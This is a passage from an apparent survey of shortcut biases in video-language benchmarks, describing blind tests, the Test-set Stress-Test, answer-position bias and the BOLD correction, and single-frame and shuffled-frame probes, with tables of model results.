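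The fix removes much of the leak, but not all of it. On the short clips, where chance accuracy under the new scoring is 9.5%, GPT-4o scored 26.5% without the video and 38.5% with 16 frames, against 67.9% for people. By the retained-share formula, the model still gets about 59% of its above-chance score from text, or (26.5 − 9.5) / (38.5 − 9.5). Presumably some edits make a sentence less likely than the original, for example by describing an unusual action or an odd order of events, and a language model can detect that within a single pair.

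Distractors can also have the opposite fault. In 2023 *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond* described image questions whose wrong answers resemble one another but not the right one, so the right one stands out. Simply making distractors more or less similar to the answer is therefore not enough. Two of the five text rules that Piercy and colleagues used are easy checks for these faults. One picks the option most like the others, and the other picks the option least like them.

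### Options that match the video too well

In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) gave five small open models the video or picture and the answer options, but not the question. A blind test does the reverse, removing the video and keeping the question. They used three video benchmarks (NExT-QA, STAR and Video-MME) and three image benchmarks. On average, the models chose the correct answer 51.6% of the time without the question, compared with 61.1% with it.

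The cause seems to be that the distractors describe things that aren't in the video. NExT-QA's distractors came from other, similar questions and were checked by hand. For a clip of a child on a slide, the wrong options might be about feeding a dog or opening a present, and only one option would match what is on screen. To test this explanation, Zhang, Li and Fernando used CLIP, a model that only scores how well a picture fits a phrase. Choosing the option CLIP scored highest gave 42.1% accuracy.

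A blind test can't detect this leak, because the clue lies in the match between the options and the footage. The leak is less serious than the others, because a model that can tell which of five events happens in a clip has understood something about the clip. But it hasn't shown that it can find the event the question refers to, which is most of the task for questions about causes or order.

The paper's figure of over 80% of questions affected overstates the problem, because it counts a question as affected if at least one of the five models gets it right without the question. Five models guessing independently among five options would do that on 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of items, compared with the 85% measured on NExT-QA. On MMStar, an image benchmark with four options per item, independent guessing would give 76%, and the measured figure is 79%. The share of items that all five models get right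 without the question is more informative. It is 27% on NExT-QA, whereas independent guessers would almost never all be right, though models with shared habits would agree more often than that.

Zhang, Li and Fernando also built a tool, GroundAttack, to replace the weak distractors. One model describes the video, and a language model uses the description to write 128 wrong answers. A program sorts these into four groups by meaning and picks the best match for the video from each. On NExT-QA, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the question fell from 62.3% to 25.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. With the question, it fell from 79.6% to 50.4%. Removing the shortcut may not explain all of that second drop, because no human study checked the new distractors, and a model that understood the video could be marked wrong for choosing one that was also true.

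### The Test-set Stress-Test

All of these clues are visible in a single item. Brown and colleagues look for patterns across a whole benchmark, which a model can exploit only after it has learned them. Their Test-set Stress-Test deliberately trains a model to guess the answers from the text, and it works as follows:

1. Take the question and options of every item, without the videos, and divide the items at random into five equal parts, called folds.
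2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four folds.
3. Have the trained model answer the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice item, its score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For an item with a numerical answer, it gets more credit the closer it comes.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out. Every item then has a bias score from a model that never trained on that item's answer.
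5. Average the bias scores, and subtract the score that the same language model gets before any training.

The subtraction in the last step removes what the model already knew, leaving what it learned from the test's patterns. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model with no visual input, and adjusted it with LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

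They ran it on two video benchmarks, VSI-Bench and Video-MME, and three image benchmarks, CV-Bench, MMMU and MMStar. CV-Bench asks about counts, positions and distances in pictures, and MMMU asks university-level questions about diagrams and other images. MMStar serves as a control because it already excludes questions that language models could answer without seeing the image.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
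|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use templates, which are fixed sentences into which a program inserts object names, and their answers follow patterns that are easy to learn. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that include one.

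A blind test would have missed some of this. The untrained model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5%), both near chance, but training on the text added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. On MMMU, GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet training on the text barely improved Qwen2-7B, so GPT-4o's blind success probably comes from knowledge rather than patterns in the test. Video-MME looks similar to MMMU, and its small gain fits the examples that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues collected, in which the clue to the answer differs from question to question.

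The gains are approximate. A different scoring rule would put CV-Bench at +18.4 and MMMU at +5.4, about the same as the control. A small gain is also weak evidence that a benchmark has no exploitable patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

Brown and colleagues offer a second version that uses a random forest, a combination of many simple decision trees. It works from hand-defined features for each type of question, such as the average size of dishwashers in the training folds, rather than from the text itself. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and reached 43.0% on VSI-Bench, against 34.0% for a baseline that relies on the most frequent answers. Its main advantage is that it shows which features it used. For questions about the size of an object, the average for that kind of object accounted for nearly all of the forest's predictive power (0.968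 out of a total of 1 across all features). Since dishwashers barely vary in size, a benchmark designer can drop them or film more unusual ones.

A carelessly designed feature can contain the answer. To check for this, a designer can shuffle the correct answers in the held-out fold, which should leave every feature value for that fold unchanged. The two versions flag mostly different questions, so neither gives a definitive list of bad ones.

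### Iterative Bias Pruning

Once every item has a bias score, a designer can remove the items with the highest scores. Iterative Bias Pruning does this in batches, repeating the diagnosis on the remaining items after each batch, until it reaches a set number of removals or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. It repeats the diagnosis because each removal changes what a model can guess. For example, if a designer deletes most counting questions whose answer is 2, the answer 3 may become the best guess.

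Removing items that a text-only model gets right is bound to lower text-only scores, so Brown and colleagues also compare the Visual Gain of each pruned benchmark with that of a copy that lost the same number of items at random. On VSI-Bench, automatic pruning within each question type removed 54% of the items and left a fine-tuned model with a Visual Gain of 14.1 to 14.7 points, a modest improvement on the 12.2 to 12.4 left by random removal. On MMMU, where the stress-test had revealed little that a text-only model could learn, pruning 100 questions did no better than random removal.

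To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version of VSI-Bench that other researchers now use, Brown and colleagues instead wrote a filter by hand for each question type. For example, one filter removed size questions whose answer was close to the average for that object. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The results below are for LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, after training on the 10,000 questions that Brown and colleagues generated with VSI-Bench's templates.

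| | Original VSI-Bench | VSI-Bench-Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Visual Gain | 12.4 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of items at random left the Visual Gain at 12.4, so the choice of items matters. But the Visual Gain grew a lot for only two of the seven models tested, the two that started with the highest blind scores. The filters also changed what the benchmark measures, since they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress-test on the filtered benchmark, which may contain new patterns. They release it as a separate test, and scores on it are not a corrected version of the original scores.

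### Would a deployed model know these patterns?

The stress-test gives its model the answers to four fifths of the test, which an ordinary model doesn't have. A critic can therefore object that the patterns it finds are accidents of this set of items. For example, if an ordinary model hasn't learned that books are nearly always the closer object in CV-Bench, that pattern doesn't raise its score.

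VSI-Bench asks many questions about each room, so a model trained on some of them learns facts about the room that help it answer the others. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The language model's gain from training barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned applies to rooms that were not in its training questions.

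Their main reply is the experiment in which training on questions generated from other rooms raised LLaVA-Video's accuracy almost as much without the video as with it. Without the video, it scored 44.7%, slightly above the 42.7% that Qwen2-7B reached by training on the test itself. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can learn the patterns without seeing the test answers. Anyone who generates training questions from similar rooms with the same templates will reproduce these patterns by accident.

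Developers do generate such data. *SIMS-V* (2025) built simulated rooms as a "train set" for VSI-Bench, and *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) used the training portions of the same 3D scans that the benchmark draws on. Both papers cite results on VSI-Bench-Debiased as evidence that their models learned to use visual information. The *SIMS-V* training raised LLaVA-Video's score on it by 7.7 points, and the two *Ouroboros-Spatial* models each scored 6.3 points lower on it than on the original. Neither figure is conclusive. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, training raised LLaVA-Video's blind score by 11.7 points even on the debiased version, so a gain there can come from text. Before any such training, LLaVA-Video scored 5.4 points lower on the debiased version than on the original, so a 6.3-point drop is about what one would see anyway. Blind runs before and after training would be more informative.

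If the training taught general spatial skill, it should also help on other spatial tests. In *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026), two models whose training data closely resembled VSI-Bench gained 14.2 and 12.7 points on that benchmark but scored up to 7.7 points lower on three other spatial benchmarks. This supports the reply, although narrow training can lower a model's scores on other tests for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

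There is less evidence of such patterns outside templated benchmarks. The *Video-Index* audit included attacks that learn from the answers to other test items, but these broke only 5 benchmarks that options and question text had not already broken. Those attacks were much weaker than a fine-tuned language model. The one modelled on the stress-test was a simple statistical classifier that predicted the answer letter, using samples of at most 300 items per benchmark. Questions written by the same language model may also share patterns, as templated questions do. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues note that GPT-4o wrote the questions in LLaVA-Video-178K, a widely used training set. If a benchmark's makers also use GPT-4o, a model trained on that set may have learned how GPT-4o tends to phrase right and wrong answers, even if it has never seen a test item.

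## Checking for clues in position

If B is the correct option more often than any other, a model that favours B will beat chance on questions it can't answer. Position within the video also matters, because a model may handle the opening minutes better than the middle. If a test asks when something happens, a model can do well by naming the times at which events usually happen.

### Uneven answer keys

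The first check, which needs no model, is to count how often each position holds the correct option. A program that always picks the most common position will score that position's share. If B is correct for 35% of the items on a four-option benchmark, always picking B scores 35%, so a model has to beat that figure instead of the usual 25%.

Most published answer keys pass this check. One attack in *Video-Index* learns which position is most often correct as it works through a benchmark, and picks it. Its median gain over chance on 113 benchmarks was zero, but it found a positional bias it could exploit on 16 of them. On SmartHome-Bench, where every item has two options, it scored 13 points above chance.

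A benchmark builder can fix an uneven answer key by shuffling the options of every item before release and updating the key to match. Options such as "both A and C" need rewriting first, because they refer to other options by position.

### Models that favour a position

An even key stops a fixed letter from paying off, but the model may still favour one. Loginova, Bezrukov and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, measured this in three open video models from 2023. They first evened out the key of Video-MME, so that each position was correct for 675 of the 2,700 items. They also labelled the options a0, a1, a2 and a3, because models may have a liking for particular letters. Then they ran the benchmark four more times, each time swapping the correct option into the same position on every item. The videos, questions and options stayed the same, but accuracy (in percent) did not:

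| Position of the correct option | Video-LLaMA | Video-LLaVA | SeViLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.2 | 24.4 | 47.1 |
| Second | 61.0 | 73.1 | 36.2 |
| Third | 37.9 | 21.0 | 36.7 |
| Fourth | 4.6 | 12.3 | 39.3 |
| Even key | 32.7 | 34.2 | 39.9 |

Video-LLaVA scores 34.2% when the correct answers are spread evenly across the option positions, and 73.1% when the correct answer is always the second option. The second score is higher than the 71.9% that GPT-4o scored on Video-MME in 2024. Video-LLaVA chose the second option on 63% of the items, and on 64% after the options were randomly shuffled, so its choices depended far more on position than on content.

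To separate position preference from understanding, Loginova and colleagues made the task impossible by removing one part of the input at a time. They replaced the video with black frames, left the question empty, or gave the options labels but no text. A model with no position preference should then choose each position equally often. When the options had no text, Video-LLaVA chose the second position on 99% of the items in STAR, a benchmark about everyday activities at home.

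On the normal STAR items, SeViLA chose each position between 21% and 29% of the time, which looks unbiased. When the option text was removed, it chose the last position 85% of the time. A position preference can stay hidden while a model has other information to use, so a tester who only counts the letters chosen in a normal run may miss it.

SeViLA was also sensitive to the number of options. When the researchers added a blank fifth option to the STAR items, it chose the blank 34% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 46.3% to 33.1%. They suspect that its training used a fixed number of options.

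Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about chance in the condition that Piercy and colleagues call "no question". This condition also withholds the options, so it measures only letter preference, and only in part, because a model that always answers B also scores at chance if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. Gemini may therefore have a letter preference, but the results show that any such preference did not raise its score on these answer keys.

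### Correcting the preference with BOLD

Loginova and colleagues use three numbers to describe a model's bias. The easiest to interpret is the standard deviation of recall across answer positions. Recall for a position is the share of questions the model gets right when the correct option is there, so the standard deviation is zero if the model does equally well wherever the answer is. The second number is the standard deviation of the F1 score, which also accounts for how often the model is right when it chooses a given position. The third uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's distribution of choices is from the distribution of correct answers.

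Their correction, BOLD (Bias Optimisation Leveraging Decomposition), assumes that the probability a model gives an option is the product of a preference for its position and an unbiased judgement of its content. It estimates the preference and divides it out:

1. Run a sample of the items, half of them in the main results, with black frames, then with empty questions, then with empty options. Record the probability that the model gives each position.
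2. For each item, add up the three probabilities for each position and rescale the sums with the softmax function, so that they total 1. Average the results over the sample to get one preference per position.
3. On every normal item, divide each option's probability by the preference for its position, rescale, and choose the largest.

Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, and its preferences for the four positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing each probability by the preference for its position gives 0.5, 1.125, 1.75 and 0.5, so the answer changes from the second option to the third.

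On STAR, BOLD reduced the standard deviation of Video-LLaVA's recall from 25.0 to 18.3 points and raised its accuracy from 34.8% to 37.2%. On Video-MME, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 18.2, but accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 34.7%. SeViLA had little bias to remove, and its accuracy on STAR fell by less than 0.1 points. BOLD is therefore useful, but it removed only about a quarter of the bias in the most biased model.

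A second version, Weighted BOLD, gives the three impossible conditions different weights. The paper lists its best result as a gain of 7.94%, which is relative to the starting accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, from 34.8% to 37.5%. The paper describes the method as unsupervised, but only the plain version works without the answer key, because the weights are chosen to even out recall, and computing recall requires the answers.

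BOLD adds only one and a half runs per item, while trying every order of five options takes 120. But it needs the probability of each option, which many commercial services don't provide. The corrected score also includes a correction that the model's users don't have, so it should appear alongside the ordinary score rather than replace it.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Anyone can shuffle the options and run the test again. Two audits from 2026 did this and seem to disagree.

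Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options once on each of their six benchmarks, with the video present, and Gemini's accuracy moved by at most 1.3 points. Replacing the option letters with digits had a similarly small effect. The researchers are cautious about this result because only 9 of the 18 confidence intervals fell within 2 points, the margin they had chosen for equivalence before computing the intervals. On Perception Test, which had 454 items, the interval ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.2.

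*Video-Index* tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, with the answer options in their original order and in eight others. Across 70 benchmarks, the median gap between the model's best and worst accuracy across the nine orders was 5 points, within the audit's noise allowance of about 5.8 points for 300 four-option items. Yet the model's answer changed on a median of 37% of items, and on 82% in DSR-Bench.

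Both results can hold at once, because accuracy is a total and changes in opposite directions cancel. Take 300 four-option items with an even key, and a model that knows the answer to 150 of them and picks the second option on the rest. It gets about 37 of those guesses right, for a score of roughly 62%. After a shuffle, a different option sits in second place on three quarters of the guessed items, so the model changes its answer on about 112 items, or 37% of the test. It still gets about a quarter of its guesses right, and the score hardly moves. (The match with the audit's 37% is partly luck, since the audit compared nine orders and not two.)

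A strong model can change fewer of its answers while its accuracy stays about the same. Gemini scored 86.7% on NExT-QA before the shuffle and 87.1% after it. Its answers can have changed only on items it got wrong at least once, which make up at most 26% of the total. The share that changed may be much smaller, but Piercy and colleagues report only the accuracy.

Testers who shuffle the options should therefore report how many answers changed as well as how far the score moved. The number of changed answers matters most to people who use results item by item, for instance to study a model's mistakes or pick out hard questions. In a single run, a model like Qwen3-VL-8B fails some items because the correct option happened to be in the wrong place. A large drop in the score suggests that the original answer key was uneven in a way that suited the model, or possibly that the model has memorized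 the published answer letters.

Circular evaluation makes shuffling the options part of the scoring. MMBench, a 2023 image benchmark, popularized the method. The tester asks a four-option question four times, moving every option along by one place each time, and counts the item as correct only if the model is right all four times. A model that always picks the same letter is right once per item, so it scores zero. A model that guesses at random each time passes about one item in 256.

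The method also penalizes occasional errors heavily. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each run passes only 66% of the items, so circular scores can't be compared directly with ordinary ones. Averaging the four runs avoids this. A model that always picks the same letter then scores exactly 25%, and the scale stays the same. Both methods require four runs per item, which takes a lot of compute with long videos. Neither removes clues in the wording, so a model that can answer from the text will do so whatever the order of the options.

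### Where the evidence lies in the video

Models can also favour one part of a video. If most questions in a benchmark concern the first few minutes, a model that handles openings well and loses track later will score higher than it should. Testers can group the questions by when the evidence appears and compare accuracy across the groups, provided the benchmark records those times, as LVBench does for its long videos. But questions about openings may simply be easier, so higher accuracy on them doesn't prove that the model favours openings.

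Video-LevelGauge, a 2025 benchmark, avoids this problem by placing the same short clip, the probe, at different points in a longer stretch of other footage and asking the same question each time. Since only the clip's position changes, any difference in accuracy comes from that position. The benchmark has 438 videos and 1,177 multiple-choice questions, and the length and type of the surrounding footage can be varied. Of the 27 models tested, many leading open ones showed a clear bias, often towards the start of the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well wherever the clip appeared.

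The benchmark probably understates the position bias. In *Video-Index*, a model without the video scored 52.7% on the benchmark's questions, against 25% by chance. If that model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it could answer about 37% of the questions from the text alone. It would get those right wherever the probe was, so the gap between its best and worst positions would shrink by about 37%. The open models of 2025 were presumably worse at answering from the text, so the effect on their results would be smaller.

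### Typical times in moment retrieval

Some video tests have no answer options. In moment retrieval, a model receives a video and a sentence such as "the person opens the door" and has to return the start and end of the matching moment. The usual score depends on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover together. If the true moment runs from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 12 to 24, the overlap is 8 seconds and the intervals together cover 14, so the IoU is 0.57. The answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

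Models that locate events in a video can exploit the times at which events typically occur. In 2020 Mayu Otani and colleagues tested this on the two most popular datasets, Charades-STA and ActivityNet Captions, with methods that never use the video. One method draws a start and an end from the times that are common in the training data, and another draws them from the times that are common for the verb in the query. These methods were competitive with published models and beat some of them. The researchers also scrambled the visual input of trained models. The scores of some barely fell, so those models had mostly learned when events tend to happen.

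Long moments make guessing even easier. A model that always returns the whole video gets an IoU equal to the share of the video that the moment fills. At a threshold of 0.5, it scores a hit on every moment that lasts at least half the video.

Yitian Yuan and colleagues responded in 2021 by re-splitting both datasets so that the typical times in the test set differ from those in the training set. They also kept a second test set with the same typical times as the training data. A model that relies on typical times scores much lower on the first test set than on the second, and the gap shows how much it relies on them.

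They also changed the score by multiplying each hit by (1 − start error) × (1 − end error), with both errors measured as fractions of the video's length. Suppose a moment runs from 30% to 90% of the way through a video and the model returns the whole video. The IoU is 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 the prediction gets full credit under the old rule and 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, under the new one.

The new division mixes items from the original training and test sets, so current models trained on the original Charades-STA training set may have already learned from items that are now in the test set. A good score on the new test set then doesn't show that a model ignores typical times, because it may have memorized the moments themselves. Testers who can't rule this out can still report the score of a guesser based on typical times next to the model's, whichever test set they use.

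## Testing whether one frame, a caption or shuffled frames are enough

A question can need the picture without needing the video. A model that gets only text can't say what colour a car is, so the item passes a blind test, yet a single frame answers it. To find such items, a tester gives the model part of the video's information and checks how much of the score survives. Each kind of reduced input takes away a different ability:

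| What the model receives | What it can no longer use |
|---|---|
| Written captions of the frames | visual detail that the captions leave out |
| Subtitles alone | everything visible |
| One frame | motion, change and events at other moments |
| All frames, shuffled | the order of events |
| All frames, reversed | the true direction of events |
| A short slice of the clip | events elsewhere in the video |

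The baseline for all of these tests is the blind score, which a model gets from the question and options alone. Items it can answer that way remain answerable with one frame, a caption or shuffled frames, so if the blind score is 45%, a one-frame score of 50% is a gain of only five points.

In a caption test, one model describes the frames and a language model answers from the descriptions. The captioner should not see the questions, or it may write the answers into its captions. A good score is weaker evidence of a shortcut than in the other tests, because the captions describe the frames in order. It does show that a rough description is enough to answer the items, so they don't test details such as which hand a cook uses.

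### One frame

*Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch et al., 2022) introduced a probe that picks the most useful frame from a handful sampled from a video, without information about their order, and answers from that frame alone. On several benchmarks it was competitive with large video models of the time. In the same year, Jie Lei, Tamara Berg and Mohit Bansal trained a model on a single frame from each video, and it beat models trained on several. Their model had a lot of pretraining and combined several frames at test time, so the result is mostly about how many frames a model needs during training.

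The result of a single-frame test depends on which frame is used. The best frame shows the most a model can do with one picture, while a random frame may miss the object in question and make an item look harder than it is. If the question is "What happens first?", the opening frame can reveal the answer.

The result also depends on the model. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested MVBench, whose 20 tasks are supposed to require reasoning over time. GPT-4o scored 47.8% with one random frame and 49.1% with the video, while Tarsier-34B, a model built for video, went from 45.1% to 67.6%. Chance was 27.3%. Testing only GPT-4o would suggest that one frame is enough for almost everything the model can answer, but Tarsier-34B's gain shows that many items can be answered better by a model that can use more frames.

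Lee, who introduced the Visual Dependency Gap, separated the contributions of one frame, more frames and their order. Sixteen open models answered the same 600 Video-MME questions with a black screen, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and the original video. These are three of them, in percent:

| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (compressed) | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
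| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 |

For the first two models, the largest gain came from seeing more frames in any order. Restoring the correct order added 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most for any of the sixteen models.

A model that does no better with the full video than with one frame may be unable to use the other frames. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic clips in which the camera pans, tilts or zooms over a still scene. No single frame shows which way the camera is moving. People named the motion correctly 98% of the time, while the models scored 10% to 20%. The models would score about the same with one frame, so a tester who compared only those two scores could wrongly conclude that one frame is enough to answer these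 items.

The REVEAL benchmark also includes clips in which no single frame shows the whole picture. Sethuraman and colleagues made four copies of each frame and blacked out all but a different quarter of each copy, so that four successive frames together show everything. On questions about the order of events, people's accuracy barely changed, from 95% to 92%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80% to 40%. When the options included "cannot answer", Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%.

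Part of that collapse may come from frame sampling. Sethuraman and colleagues raised the clips from 24 to 96 frames per second but gave Gemini only 24 frames per second. If the software took every fourth frame, it may have passed on the same quarter of the picture each time. The open models got 64 frames per clip, so they also missed some frames.

### Choosing the frames or cutting out a slice

*TempCore* (Ok and Lee, 2025) tested whether it matters which frames a model sees. It used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rank a video's frames by how well they matched the question and its correct answer. Eight small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, answered each item twice, once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst-matching.

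An item's Frame Selection Sensitivity is the share of models that answer it correctly with the best frames minus the share that do so with the worst. Ok and Lee count an item as sensitive if the difference is above 0.15 in either direction. With eight models, this means the number answering correctly must change by at least two. Ok and Lee also exclude items that at least half of the models answer correctly from a plain grey image. The second column below shows the share of sensitive items that remains.

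| Benchmark | Sensitive items | Accuracy, evenly spaced frames | Accuracy, best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 5.5% | 48.7% | 54.5% |
| NExT-QA | 7.3% | 58.9% | 68.0% |
| EgoSchema | 19.2% | 38.1% | 52.8% |
| LongVideoBench | 19.5% | 46.9% | 67.5% |
| Video-MME | 25.6% | 46.4% | 73.9% |
| MLVU | 31.0% | 51.5% | 77.3% |

The low shares don't mean that the other items are easy or can be answered from one frame. An item that all eight models get wrong both times has a sensitivity of zero. On Video-MME the models answered only 44% of the insensitive items correctly with evenly spaced frames, so many of those items may have been too hard for them. The method almost guarantees low scores for short clips, because 32 frames taken from different seconds cover most of a short clip whichever frames the program selects. The measure also misses questions about order, since both sets of frames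 can contain all the events. Ok and Lee state that it captures a necessary condition for temporal reasoning, not a sufficient one. People's ratings of how temporal an item is correlated with its sensitivity at 0.39, which gives the measure some support.

The last column shows results for short slices of video. Ok and Lee extracted ten frames per second and slid a window of 32 neighbouring frames, about three seconds, along each video. They ran the model on up to 50 windows and counted the item as correct if any window gave the right answer. Taken literally, the result means that three well-chosen seconds are enough to answer 74% of Video-MME, far more than the models answer correctly with frames from the whole video.

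That figure is too high, because a model with 50 attempts will sometimes pick the right option by luck. The gain from choosing the best window was 25.1 points even on items that the first test had classed as insensitive to frame choice, compared with 31.6 points on items that benefit from the best-matching frames. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on finding the right moment. A fairer test would fix the slice in advance, for instance by asking annotators to mark where the evidence is, and run the model on it once. If accuracy is much higher on the slice than on the full video, the item mainly tests whether the model can find the moment. If the slice is not enough to answer the question, the item needs events from different parts of the video.

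### Shuffled and reversed frames

Cores and colleagues built TVBench because MVBench scores hardly changed when they shuffled the frames. Its ten tasks include counting repeated actions, saying which way an object moves and choosing which of two actions came first. The options are hard to separate without the order. An MVBench question about a change of scene might offer "from work to the gym" for a video that shows neither, while TVBench offers "from the bus to prison" and "from prison to the bus". Tarsier-34B's accuracy, in percent, shows the difference:

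| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Text only | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One frame | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled video | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed video | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Original video | 67.6 | 55.5 |

On TVBench, Tarsier-34B loses nearly all of its above-chance accuracy when the frames are shuffled. Its score on reversed video is below chance, which is stronger evidence that it follows the order of the frames. A car that moves left in the original moves right in the reversed clip, but the answer key stays the same, so a model that reads the motion correctly is marked wrong. On questions about direction of movement, reversing the video cut Tarsier-34B's accuracy from 48.3% to 4.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

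Reversing and shuffling a clip's frames can give different results. On MVBench, shuffling lowered the model's score by 6.4 points, while reversal didn't lower it. A reversed clip keeps neighbouring frames together, but a shuffled one breaks up every movement and looks like nothing in the training data. Either effect can lower the score, so a drop after shuffling doesn't by itself prove that an item depends on which event came first.

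TVBench was hard for the models of 2024, and Tarsier-34B had the best overall score among those that Cores and colleagues first tested. In their November 2026 update, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.7%. The shuffling results above come from the older models. Stronger models may get the answers in other ways, so anyone relying on TVBench now should repeat the shuffling test with a current model.

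In *TOMATO*, Shangguan and colleagues (2024) turned these checks into three measures for any supposedly temporal benchmark. Multi-Frame Gain compares accuracy with many frames and with one. Frame Order Sensitivity compares accuracy with frames in order and shuffled. Frame Information Disparity measures how unevenly the useful information is spread across frames, since a model may need only one frame if that frame holds nearly all of it. They found that models can answer many questions in existing benchmarks from a single frame, a few frames or frames out of order. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a 57.3-point gap between people and models on TOMATO's questions.

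### When shuffling doesn't lower the score

If shuffling the frames doesn't change the score, the questions may not require temporal information. The model may also have been unable to use the frame order, or it may have worked out the original order from the shuffled frames.

Some models clearly can't use frame order on TVBench. VideoChat2 scored 35.0% with the original videos and 34.7% with shuffled ones, while Tarsier-34B lost 17.5 points on the same questions. The questions need order, but VideoChat2 was already close to chance on the original videos, so shuffling could barely lower its score. A shuffle test is therefore informative only for a model that scores well above the blind and one-frame results on the original videos.

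Lee's sixteen models are a harder case. Lee writes that no current architecture uses temporal order at the tested frame rate of one frame every four seconds, but also that the claim is about the benchmark and not about what models can do. Results on another benchmark favour the second reading. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, ran similar comparisons on TempCompass, a set of 1,580 questions about short clips. For Qwen3-VL, averaged over the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, accuracy with the full video exceeded the reduced versions by these amounts, in points:

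| Kind of question | Gain over one frame | Gain over shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 52 | 37 |
| Order of events | 21 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 19 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 1 |
| Action | 5 | 1 |
| All questions | 21 | 15 |

Lee found that Qwen3-VL-8B did not benefit from frame order on Video-MME, scoring 0.8 points higher with shuffled frames. Models of the same family lose 15 points on TempCompass when frames are shuffled, so the Video-MME result is probably due more to the benchmark's questions, or to the sparse frames, than to the model. Lee also tested higher frame rates, but compared the full video only with a black screen, so those runs don't show whether order matters more when frames are closer together.

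Rahman's figures also show why a tester needs to try both a single frame and shuffled frames. Questions about speed need several frames but not their order. On questions about the order of events, the clip's first frame alone beat the shuffled video by about 9 points because it reveals which event comes first.

A model can work out the order of shuffled frames from what they show. For example, a candle gets shorter as it burns. In REVEAL, Sethuraman and colleagues tested whether models assume the usual order by rearranging whole steps of cooking videos, so that a dish might appear on the plate before anyone cooks it. They asked which step came first or last, or what order the steps ran in. People were right 94.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%, GPT-5-nano 24.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16.0%. Across these clips, blank clips and unrelated clips, 56% to 70% of the models' errors were the most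 plausible answer from the text. Choosing the most plausible answer works on ordinary cooking videos, and it would still work if the frames were shuffled.

Models are similarly biased toward the usual direction of events. All seven models that Rahman tested scored 19 to 33 points lower on TempCompass's 95 reversed clips than on the forward versions. For six of the seven, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers on reversed clips would have been correct for the forward version, about twice the rate expected from random mistakes. For a reversed clip of a building going up, which looks like a demolition, models answered that the building was "being constructed".

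A model can also get the order of frames from numbers that accompany them. Many systems write a timestamp before each frame, and the network attaches a position code that marks the frame's place in the sequence. Rahman separated these codes from the pictures by playing clips backwards in two ways. In one run the codes followed the new order, as they would in a reversed video file. In the other, each frame kept its original code. The results below are for TVBench questions about direction of movement, where random guessing would score 25%.

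| Model | Codes follow new order: answer fits reversed clip | Original codes kept: answer fits reversed clip | Original codes kept: answer fits original clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

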